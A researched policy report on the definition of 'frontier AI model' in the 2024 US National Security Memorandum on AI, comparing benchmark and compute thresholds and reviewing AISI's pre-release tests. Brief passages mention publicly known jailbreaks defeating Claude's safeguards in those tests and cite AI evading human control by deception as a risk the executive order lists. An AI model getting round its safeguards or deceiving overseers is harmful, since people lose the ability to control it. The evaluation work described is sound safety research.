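# The definition of "frontier AI model" in the 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI

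## What did the memorandum mean by a "frontier AI model"?

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) was a directive on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024. It set out how American defence, intelligence and other agencies should buy, use, protect and test AI. It also gave the US government a definition of the most advanced systems, which it called "frontier AI models". The definition determined which models the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would try to test before their release, if their developers agreed. President Donald Trump replaced the memorandum with his own directive in June 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

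A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the people who run federal agencies. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is addressed to officials ranging from the vice president and cabinet secretaries to the directors of the CIA and the National Security Agency, but not to any company. Section 8 limited agencies' tasks to what existing law and budgets allowed, and it created no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court. A company therefore had no new obligations to the government if its model met the definition, and nothing to appeal if it didn't.

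On the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024), a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make the AI companies' voluntary safety promises binding. A senior official replied that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was mainly about the government's own commitments.

The memorandum originated in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Section 4.8 of that order (Federal Register, 2023) gave two senior White House officials 270 days to oversee the drafting of a memorandum on AI in military and intelligence work, including the threat from adversaries' use of it. The section did not call for a definition of frontier models, but the drafters added one. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), and the memorandum stayed in effect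 for more than sixteen months afterward.

### Two yardsticks

A rule for the most advanced models needs a way to tell them apart from the rest, and rule-writers have mostly used either benchmark scores or training compute. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, such as science questions or programming problems, on which people score and compare AI models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

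*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares definitions based on compute with definitions based on capability. Compute is easy to measure and verify. Developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether a rule will apply to them, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and better algorithms let developers build capable models below any fixed compute threshold. A definition based on capability avoids the first proxy, but somebody has to decide which abilities count and how much of them is enough.

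The memorandum's definition is of the capability kind.

### The wording

Section 7(a)(v) of the memorandum defines a frontier AI model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance". The yardstick can be any benchmark that is both "publicly available" and "widely accepted", or else "similar assessments", and the abilities that count are reasoning, science and "overall capabilities". The definition contains nothing else, and nearly every phrase in it leaves something unspecified.

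The requirement that a model be "general-purpose" narrows the definition most. In the speech announcing the memorandum, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Biden's national security adviser gave protein folding as his first example. He described how Google DeepMind's AI had predicted the structure of almost every protein known to science within about four years. A system that does only that is not a frontier AI model under section 7, however far ahead of its rivals it is. The drafters had large language models in mind, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, writes in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that the memorandum mostly does not address the face recognition, voice recognition and other specialised systems of 2012 to 2022,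 while a companion framework issued the same day covers all types of AI.

The memorandum does not specify how close counts as "near", so it is unclear whether the category includes the best three models or the best thirty, or whether a model six months behind the leader still belongs. It also does not fix the date of the comparison. If competitors overtake a model whose abilities have not changed, it stops being a frontier model at some unstated point.

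A bill in California shows how else the drafters might have done it. The version of the state's AI safety bill SB 1047 that its Senate passed in May 2024, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well, on common benchmarks, as a model of that size from 2024. That second test uses benchmarks too, but it compares every later model with a fixed point in the past, so the category would have swelled year after year as ordinary models caught up with the best of 2024. The memorandum's category moves with the leaders and need not grow at all. (The California legislature dropped the benchmark test from the final bill, and the governor vetoed the bill anyway.)

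Both ways of measuring are also loosely defined. A benchmark has to be public and "widely accepted", but the text doesn't specify by whom. The alternative, "similar assessments", has no such conditions, so an agency could apparently rely on private or even classified tests, provided they measure the same broad abilities. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Biden told AISI to develop or recommend benchmarks for science, mathematics, code generation and general reasoning. That list overlaps heavily with section 7, and AISI's benchmarks might have become the official standard, but no provision connects them to that section. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, welcomed AISI's task in the think tank's annotated text of the memorandum, CNAS (2024). Withers singled out current models' limited ability to keep working towards a goal over long periods as the weakness most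 worth watching. Section 7 covers that ability only under the catch-all "overall capabilities".

The definition also calls a *model* a kind of *system*, although the memorandum borrows its definitions of those terms from Executive Order 14110, which keeps them apart. In the order, an AI model is the component of an information system that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is any software, hardware, tool or application that runs wholly or partly on AI. Read strictly, the memorandum's definition could therefore cover a whole product, including its search tools and safety filters, and not just the trained network inside it. The drafters probably did not intend much by this, since their definition of "AI safety" a few lines earlier lists AI models and "the systems that integrate them" separately. But a tester would want to know which to score, because the same network can do better or worse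 depending on the tools around it.

The definition contains no numerical threshold and no list of models. It also names no official to settle doubtful cases, so that decision presumably fell to whichever agency was testing the model. The definition doesn't mention danger, so a model that excelled at everything would qualify even if it were harmless.

### The older term, and the 10^26 figure

Danger is at the centre of the term that the US government was already using. Executive Order 14110 had defined a "dual-use foundation model", and under the text in the Federal Register a model has to meet every one of these conditions:

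- Its training data are broad.
- It generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns by predicting parts of its own training data, without people labelling the answers.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- It applies across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

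The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets; and evading human control by deception. Safeguards that block the dangerous uses do not exempt a model that has the underlying ability.

The figure of 10^26 operations often attached to this term comes from a different part of the order. Section 4.2 required companies to report to the government on their work on dual-use foundation models, and it told the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions that would trigger a report. Until the secretary did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The order also required reports on computing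 clusters able in theory to perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* treats these as complementary definitions of one term: a broad description that calls for judgement, and a placeholder compute threshold that a company can check against its own records. The memorandum imports only the description, because section 7 adopts the definitions "set forth in section 3" of the order, and the threshold is in section 4.2. Neither of the terms that the memorandum defines or borrows for advanced models depends on a compute threshold.

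### Which term applied where

The memorandum switches between "frontier AI model" and the borrowed term, and its chemical and biological provisions add a third term that it never defines.

| Task | Section | Term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's role as contact point for voluntary testing | 3.3(c) | frontier AI model |
| AISI's tests of at least two models before release | 3.3(e)(i) | frontier AI model |
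| AISI's annual report to the president on safety assessments | 3.3(e)(v) | frontier AI model |
| Department of Energy's nuclear and radiological evaluations | 3.3(f)(iii)(A) | frontier AI model |
| Sharing AI across national security agencies | 4.1(j) | frontier AI model |
| AISI's guidance for developers on managing risk | 3.3(e)(ii) | dual-use foundation model |
| Warning a developer that its model could seriously harm the public | 3.3(e)(iv) | dual-use foundation model |
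| Safety practices for agencies' own biological and chemical models | 3.3(g)(iii) | dual-use foundation model |
| Classified evaluations of chemical and biological threats | 3.3(g)(i) | "advanced AI models" (undefined) |

Roughly, the new term determines which models agencies test, and the old one determines what they tell developers about risk. This makes some sense, because nobody can be sure that a model has dangerous abilities until someone has tested it, so a term that depends on those abilities is a poor way to choose what to test. General performance is easier to establish beforehand.

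For the leading chatbots of 2024, the choice of term may have made little difference, since a model near the top of the benchmarks could well be large, broad and at least arguably dangerous. For other models it could matter. Suppose a large model from two years earlier can help an amateur make a pathogen, but a dozen newer models now outscore it. It would still be a dual-use foundation model, so a warning to its developer would go through AISI, but the testing provisions would no longer cover it. A model with only eight billion parameters that scored near the top would be a frontier AI model and a candidate for testing, but it would be too small to meet the older definition. AISI would still have communicated with its developer, because the testing provision separately required the institute to share its results.

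The biological provisions fit the borrowed definition least well. Section 3.3(g)(iii) concerns dual-use foundation models that are "substantially trained on biological or chemical data", while the definition requires broad training data and a wide range of uses. A model built purely for biology might be what the drafters were worried about and still meet neither condition.

### Why performance?

The memorandum gives no reason for choosing performance over compute, and neither did the officials on the White House call. The choice is a little surprising, because the people around the memorandum thought compute mattered a great deal. Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser for AI, said at CSIS in December 2024 that he had long believed computing power was central to frontier AI, according to the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). In CSET's *The National Security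 Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observed that frontier models need orders of magnitude more compute than earlier kinds of AI, and that the memorandum focuses on protecting and promoting compute.

The officials did explain the focus on general-purpose systems. Echoing the memorandum, Buchanan described a "paradigm shift within AI" from tools trained for one task to systems that can do many. Buchanan granted that defence officials could fairly say they had been using AI for decades, but said the older kind was no longer enough. Sullivan focused on speed and uncertainty. Some experts expected explosive progress within the decade and others expected a plateau, and Sullivan wanted a policy that would work in either case.

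A relative definition suits that aim because it covers the leading models whether the field advances quickly or stalls. The drafters were certainly thinking about durability. In the same section they defined "critical technical artifacts", the files and information that would let an outsider recreate a model, and added that future paradigms might rely on different ones. Still, this explanation is inferred from the text, and a simpler one may work as well. A reporting requirement needs a clear threshold so that companies know whether they must comply. Nobody had to comply with the memorandum's testing provisions, so the drafters could use a vaguer definition.

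Twelve weeks later, the same administration again used compute in a definition, this time relative to the state of the art. Executive Order 14141 of 14 January 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), defined a "frontier AI data center" as one able to develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art in either performance or the computing resources used in development. The order compared the model with the state of the art at the time of its development, whereas the memorandum had set no date for the comparison. The wording had greater practical consequences here than in the memorandum, whose tests were voluntary, because the order directed the Departments of Defense and Energy each to find, if possible, at least three sites on federal land that they could lease to companies for building such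 data centres.

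## How can one tell whether a model is "near the cutting edge"?

To apply section 7, an official would have to choose a test, find the best score on it and decide how large a gap still counts as "near". The memorandum doesn't specify any of these, so the easiest way to see how the definition works is to try it on real models. This section uses the models of November 2026, even though Trump had rescinded the memorandum five months earlier.

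A natural yardstick is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests on AI models. The current version, launched in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), combines nine benchmarks and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score in November, 65 (Voss, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts it five points above GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57, so its score must be about 62.

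The best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, is harder to name. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46 in October, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. Among models with released weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored highest, at 32 each.

The three cut-offs below are illustrations, and none of them comes from the memorandum.

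| Model | Score | Within 10% of the top (58.5 or more) | Within 20 points (45 or more) | Within 25 points (40 or more) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 | yes | yes | yes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | no | yes | yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | 46 | no | yes | yes |
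| Muse Wonder | 44 | no | no | yes |
| Muse Ember | 36 | no | no | no |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 (October) | 32 | no | no | no |

Meta's Muse Wonder misses the 20-point cut-off by one point but easily meets the 25-point one. The phrase "near the cutting-edge" gives no basis for choosing between the two cut-offs.

A model's score can also change by more than a point. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in October and 59 in November, and the 10% line falls between the two. Settings change scores far more. In October, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, where it does less work on each task, and 58 at its highest, which cost about ten times as much. An official who tested it at the lowest setting would have ranked it below Muse Ember.

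A model can also stop being near the cutting edge because a better one is released. On 27 October, GPT-6 Astra was in second place with a score of 57, one point behind the leader. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, GPT-6 Astra's unchanged score fell more than 10% below the leader's.

### Other yardsticks

Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes a rival measure. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* uses a statistical model to combine scores from many benchmarks, and infers how hard each benchmark is from the results of the models that took it. The two indexes agree about the top. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's as well, as Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports. (Neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees when Hong tried them on real tasks from the organisation. That makes no difference under a relative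 definition.)

Below the top two, the agreement becomes unreliable and the 10% rule fails. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had 166 points when it led Epoch's index. Ten per cent below that is 149.4, so GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, would still count as near the cutting edge with its 150 points.

But Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150. Had it chosen 30 and 50 instead, every gap between models would be the same, but the leader would score 66, the cut-off would be 59.4, and GPT-5 would miss it by more than nine points. A percentage of the top score is meaningless on such a scale, so a rule would have to use a gap in points.

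A gap in points can be converted into time. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. If "near" means no more than six months behind, a model could therefore trail the leader by up to seven points. The leader has 166, so the cutoff would be 159. Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and GPT-5.6 Sol (162) would count as near, but GPT-5.5, which had about 158 in Epoch's spring 2026 data, would not. However, Epoch's error range for GPT-5.5 ran from 155 to 166, so its true score could be on either side of the cutoff.

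Open-weight models do much better on this index. Epoch AI calculated that in the first months of 2026 the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points, or four months. A ten-point tolerance would include them. On the Artificial Analysis index in October, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader and the best models with released weights were 26 behind. The dates differ, but the choice of tests clearly matters too, since Artificial Analysis had put the open-weight gap at three points under the previous version of its index.

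A model's rank also depends on which ability is tested. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on Epoch's general scale but lost to it by three on software engineering. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the coding tests in the Artificial Analysis index, but got little more than half the leader's score on a test of scientific research tasks. Section 7 mentions reasoning, science and "overall capabilities" but not coding, so an official might reasonably have given the science result more weight.

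Ranking models by user preference gives yet another order. On Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers, Muse Wonder ranked fourth in the week of 16 to 22 November, three places above Claude Fable 5.2. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the ranking, warns that it reflects subjective taste and not absolute ability. An official could disregard the ranking for that reason, though it is public and widely viewed.

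### Worn-out and leaked tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. A mediocre model can score close to an excellent one on a saturated test, which is a problem for a definition that depends on how close a model is to the cutting edge.

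The physics benchmark CritPt shows how this happens. It has 70 research-level questions, and Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had answered correctly in all five of their attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% (about 29 questions) and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45% (18 questions). If both had also answered the 30 dropped questions correctly, they would have about 59 and 48 correct answers on the full test. Kimi's score would then rise from 63% of GPT-6 Astra's to 81% without any change in either model's ability at physics.

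The other problem is that benchmark questions on the internet can end up in the training data, and a model may then score well by remembering the answers. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified (September 2026), once a standard test of programming, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Its reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the checks it audited rejected correct solutions.

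*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared models on eight private and nine public benchmarks. The public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, which suggests that public tests can mislead. They were still informative, since both sets showed much the same trend.

This matters for the memorandum because its definition turns first to "publicly available" benchmarks. If that means the questions must be public, the definition puts first the tests that leak most easily. If public scores are enough, an index can qualify while keeping its questions secret. Artificial Analysis has moved in that direction, and 60% of its index now rests on private questions or withheld answers. The wording gave no warning about bad tests, but it did not force officials to use them, since they could have relied on "similar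 assessments" instead.

New tests may not solve this for long. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled human, and found that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. An official benchmark would have needed new tasks constantly.

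### Models without scores

A model that nobody outside the company has used has no public scores, which makes it harder to choose models for testing before release. The developer's own results may be the only ones for a while. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent evaluators could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

Developers' own results need careful reading. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may choose evaluations that flatter their models. It offsets this with its own tests and independently run leaderboards, but these are little help before outsiders have access to the model. Scores also depend on the test conditions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores at the highest effort setting and, unless otherwise noted, with safeguards on. Safeguards can lower scores or make them harder to interpret. In the Artificial Analysis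 tests, for example, Claude Fable 5 passed roughly 8% of tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A government tester would presumably want to know what the model could do without safeguards.

A company can give an outside evaluator early access to a model, as Anthropic did when it let Artificial Analysis test Fable 5 before launch. An official could also guess from the previous version, since a successor to the leading model will probably be near the cutting edge. Developers also generally want people to know when their models are strong. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and a company that makes that claim can hardly deny that its model is near the cutting edge.

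The definition covers only "general-purpose" models, so it excludes a dangerous model built purely for biology, however close to the cutting edge it is. Benchmarks may also understate such a model's abilities. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low scores on its index despite being very capable in their own field.

### Would a compute threshold work better?

Some laws instead use a numerical threshold for training compute. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the duties for such models began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Executive Order 14110 had used for its reporting rule.

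Numbers like these solve several of the problems above. Because developers know the total early, an unreleased model is no harder to classify than a released one, and the answer does not depend on effort settings or on which benchmark has leaked. The drawback is that the total may reveal rather little about what the model can do. Epoch AI lists estimates of training compute beside its scores:

| Model | Release | Estimated operations | Epoch score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
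| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | yes | no |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | no | no |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | no | no |

Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, yet their scores are indistinguishable within Epoch's error ranges. The European compute threshold covers GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3.2, which scores 20 points higher and used a fifth of the compute. California's threshold covers Grok 4 but not GPT-5. Epoch labels its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, so they could be far off. This uncertainty is a small drawback of using compute as the measure, since outsiders often have to guess a total that the developer knows.

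Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain part of the mismatch. Dean Ball later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They mainly criticize SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models by thinking for longer before it answered. A threshold based on training compute does not count the computation a model uses to answer questions. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

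Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that training compute will stay easy to count. They ask whether the total should include the computation used to generate artificial training data, or a failed training run that the company had to restart. If a model keeps learning after release, it is unclear when its training ends. A legislature can settle these questions, but different states may settle them differently, and companies will have a reason to stay just under the threshold.

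A fixed compute threshold also catches more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 training operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. They also tried a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which caught a steady 14 to 16 models a year in their median forecast. Such a rule would have given the memorandum a numerical threshold that could be checked and that moved with the field, although it would still have missed efficient models such as Kimi K2.5.

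Any test that compares a model with its contemporaries, whether by compute or performance, eventually excludes older models that are still dangerous. A fixed threshold continues to cover them, but it also covers a growing number of harmless models. Which error is worse depends on the category's purpose. If it is used to choose new models to test, excluding older ones does little harm, because they should already have been tested. If it is used in a rule about securing or withdrawing dangerous models, excluding them would be a serious gap.

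### Update the rule, or regulate the company?

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that a capable body regularly update what the definition covers. The memorandum's category moved with the cutting edge, so it needed only a body to identify which models it currently covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan are less hopeful about updating compute thresholds. They argue that even if an expert regulator revised the threshold on time, compute would be an increasingly poor proxy.

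They would rather regulate developers than sort models. Their proposed law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI, a figure they offer only as an illustration. Companies change more slowly than models, and generalist lawmakers can follow spending. Some risks, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee, also have little to do with any particular model. Whether such a rule covered Meta would depend on the company's spending, so nobody would need to ask whether Muse Wonder was one point short.

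The proposal also has gaps. A company that built a strong model cheaply could stay under the spending limit, and a small laboratory with a dangerous biology model almost certainly would. Ball and Ramakrishnan expressly leave narrow systems aside. The proposal also wouldn't have determined which models AISI should test, since a large developer has many.

One of their objections to capability-based rules mostly does not apply to the memorandum. They point out that if a law covers only models with dangerous properties, developers have a reason not to look for those properties. Section 7 depended on general performance, which companies measure and publicise anyway, and it attached no burden to a high score that might have discouraged them from doing so.

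With testing voluntary, the vagueness did less harm than the worked example might suggest. AISI had to seek tests of at least two frontier models, and the top two models of November 2026 on either index would have qualified under any sensible reading of "near". The doubtful cases were lower in the rankings, where the vagueness mostly gave the institute discretion. It could have decided either way on testing Muse Wonder, and no outsider could have used the memorandum's text to show that the decision was wrong.

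## What testing did the memorandum order, and what was done?

Section 3.3 of the memorandum assigned unclassified testing of AI models to AISI and classified testing to the security agencies. It made AISI the government's main point of contact for private developers and required it to build a lasting capacity to test frontier AI models before release for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and autonomy. AISI would also look at risks to civil rights, such as discrimination, where appropriate. The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risk.

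AISI had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to "pursue" preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". It had to find out whether a model could:

- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities.

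AISI would then report the risks and any suitable remedies to the president's national security adviser, other agencies and the developer. The procedure ended with this report and gave no official the power to delay a release or make a developer act on the findings.

The National Security Agency (NSA) was to develop rapid classified tests of how far a model could accelerate cyberattacks. The Department of Energy was to develop similar tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. Its testers would examine models largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training that might bring out more ability).

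The table lists the main tasks, their deadlines (counted from 24 October 2024), and what public records show about each task up to 5 June 2026, when Trump rescinded the memorandum.

| Task | Deadline | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI: act as main contact and lead voluntary testing | none | met |
| NSA: develop classified cyber tests | 21 February 2025 | not publicly known |
| Energy: seek a capacity for nuclear and radiological tests | 21 February 2025 | not publicly known |
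| AISI: pursue tests of two frontier models before release | 22 April 2025 | probably met, though public reports establish only one test |
| Energy: complete first evaluations of a frontier model | 22 April 2025 | not publicly known |
| AISI: issue guidance for developers | 22 April 2025 | apparently missed (draft only) |
| AISI: develop or recommend benchmarks | 22 April 2025 | apparently missed |
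| Energy, Homeland Security and AISI: plan classified chemical and biological tests | 22 May 2025 | not publicly known |
| AISI: first annual report to the president | 21 July 2025 | not publicly known |
| Energy: first annual assessment for the president | 21 July 2025 | not publicly known |

The unknowns are mostly classified work or reports to the president, and the memorandum did not require anyone to publish either.

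### The two published tests

AISI already had access to models when Biden signed the memorandum, which gave that arrangement presidential backing. Eight weeks earlier, on 29 August 2024, AISI had announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release.

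Two public reports followed, both written with the UK AI Safety Institute. The first covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second covered OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests during a limited period of access, and they shared their findings with the developer before release.

For many of the tests, the evaluators ran the model as an agent. According to US AISI and UK AISI's (2024) technical report on Claude, software sent the model a task and a list of tools, ran whatever command the model proposed inside a sealed-off computer environment, and returned the result so that the model could choose its next step. This continued until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Staff first tried the tests on a practice set of tasks to fix faults that might make the model look weaker than it was.

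The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best rival" means the highest score among the models the institutes used for comparison in that round.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
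| "Apprentice" cyber challenges (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Claude solved 13 of the public cyber challenges, against 14 for the comparison model. o1 solved 18, including three cryptography problems that no other model solved. A challenge counted as solved if o1 succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. o1 averaged 35% on single attempts, against 30% for the best rival, according to the o1 technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). That report also gives o1 46% on the UK's apprentice-level challenges, while NIST's web summary gives 36%.

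Scores from the two rounds are hard to compare. The upgraded Claude scored 57% at improving machine-learning models in the first round. A month later it was one of the comparison models for o1, yet the best of those models scored only 49%. On general reasoning, the best comparison model in the second round scored 58%, although no model in the first round had a published score above 47%. The institutes must have changed their tasks or set-ups, or left some models out of one of the rounds. Anyone using these figures to decide whether a model was "near the cutting edge" would have needed to compare scores from the same round.

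Only the US institute published biology results. It tested the models on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research and compared their scores with those of PhD-level experts. Without tools, Claude scored well below the experts in every category except reading tables in research papers. With bioinformatics software, it scored higher than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models and also improved with tools.

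The Claude tests also covered safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, got past the tested version's built-in safeguards in most cases. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said that the biology and safeguard results raised "alarming questions about the state of AI safety". NIST noted that the safeguard result matched earlier research on other systems.

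Both reports carry a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. The institutes spent far less on each task than paying a human to do it would have cost, so the scores could understate what a determined user might achieve. The version of o1 they tested was also an early one that had trouble using tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned for release.

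### Did these tests satisfy the order?

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so AISI had finished its pre-release testing before the order existed. The order to test "within 180 days" is more naturally read as requiring new testing, though it could be read as setting only a latest date, in which case the earlier work would count.

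OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, well within the period, and the model was among the most capable by any sensible measure. The tests covered most of the areas on the memorandum's list, including cyber operations and biology, and the software tests bear on whether a model could help build other models. Neither report has a separate section on autonomous malicious behaviour, although the agent tests give some indirect evidence of it. AISI gave OpenAI its findings before release, as the memorandum required. There is no record of whether AISI also briefed the national security adviser.

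That leaves one clear case out of two. A third published exercise doesn't add another, because it tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was already public. According to NIST, AISI tested that model with its British and Singaporean counterparts in October and November 2024, mainly to practise working together.

AISI may well have run a second qualifying test that it never published. The memorandum also required AISI only to *pursue* two tests, and its standing agreements with two leading developers were arguably enough to meet that requirement. AISI therefore probably did what was required, partly because the wording was so lenient.

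AISI involved other agencies quickly. On 20 November 2024 it set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department's membership included the NSA, and the Energy Department's included ten of its national laboratories. NIST said the taskforce put the memorandum's approach into practice, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had also reviewed records of o1's attempts at the cyber challenges. This shows that the agencies were cooperating, but not that the NSA or the Energy Department had its classified tests ready on time.

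### Guidance that stayed in draft

AISI came close to completing its guidance for developers. It had published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in July 2024, and it published a second on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft added appendices on measuring misuse risk, on cybersecurity, and on chemical and biological misuse, all of which the memorandum had called for. It also put more weight on assessing "marginal risk", the danger a particular model adds to what already exists.

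The comment period closed on 15 March 2025, more than five weeks before the deadline. No final version seems to have appeared. A presentation by NIST (March 2026) covers three later documents in the same series, AI 800-2 to 800-4, but doesn't mention AI 800-1. NIST's running list of the institute's releases includes the second draft and nothing after it, though the list is incomplete.

"After the publication" of AISI's safety guidance on biological and chemical models, federal agencies that developed and released their own models in those fields also had to adopt it. The guidance has no final version, so if a draft for comment doesn't count as publication, that duty never began.

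### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

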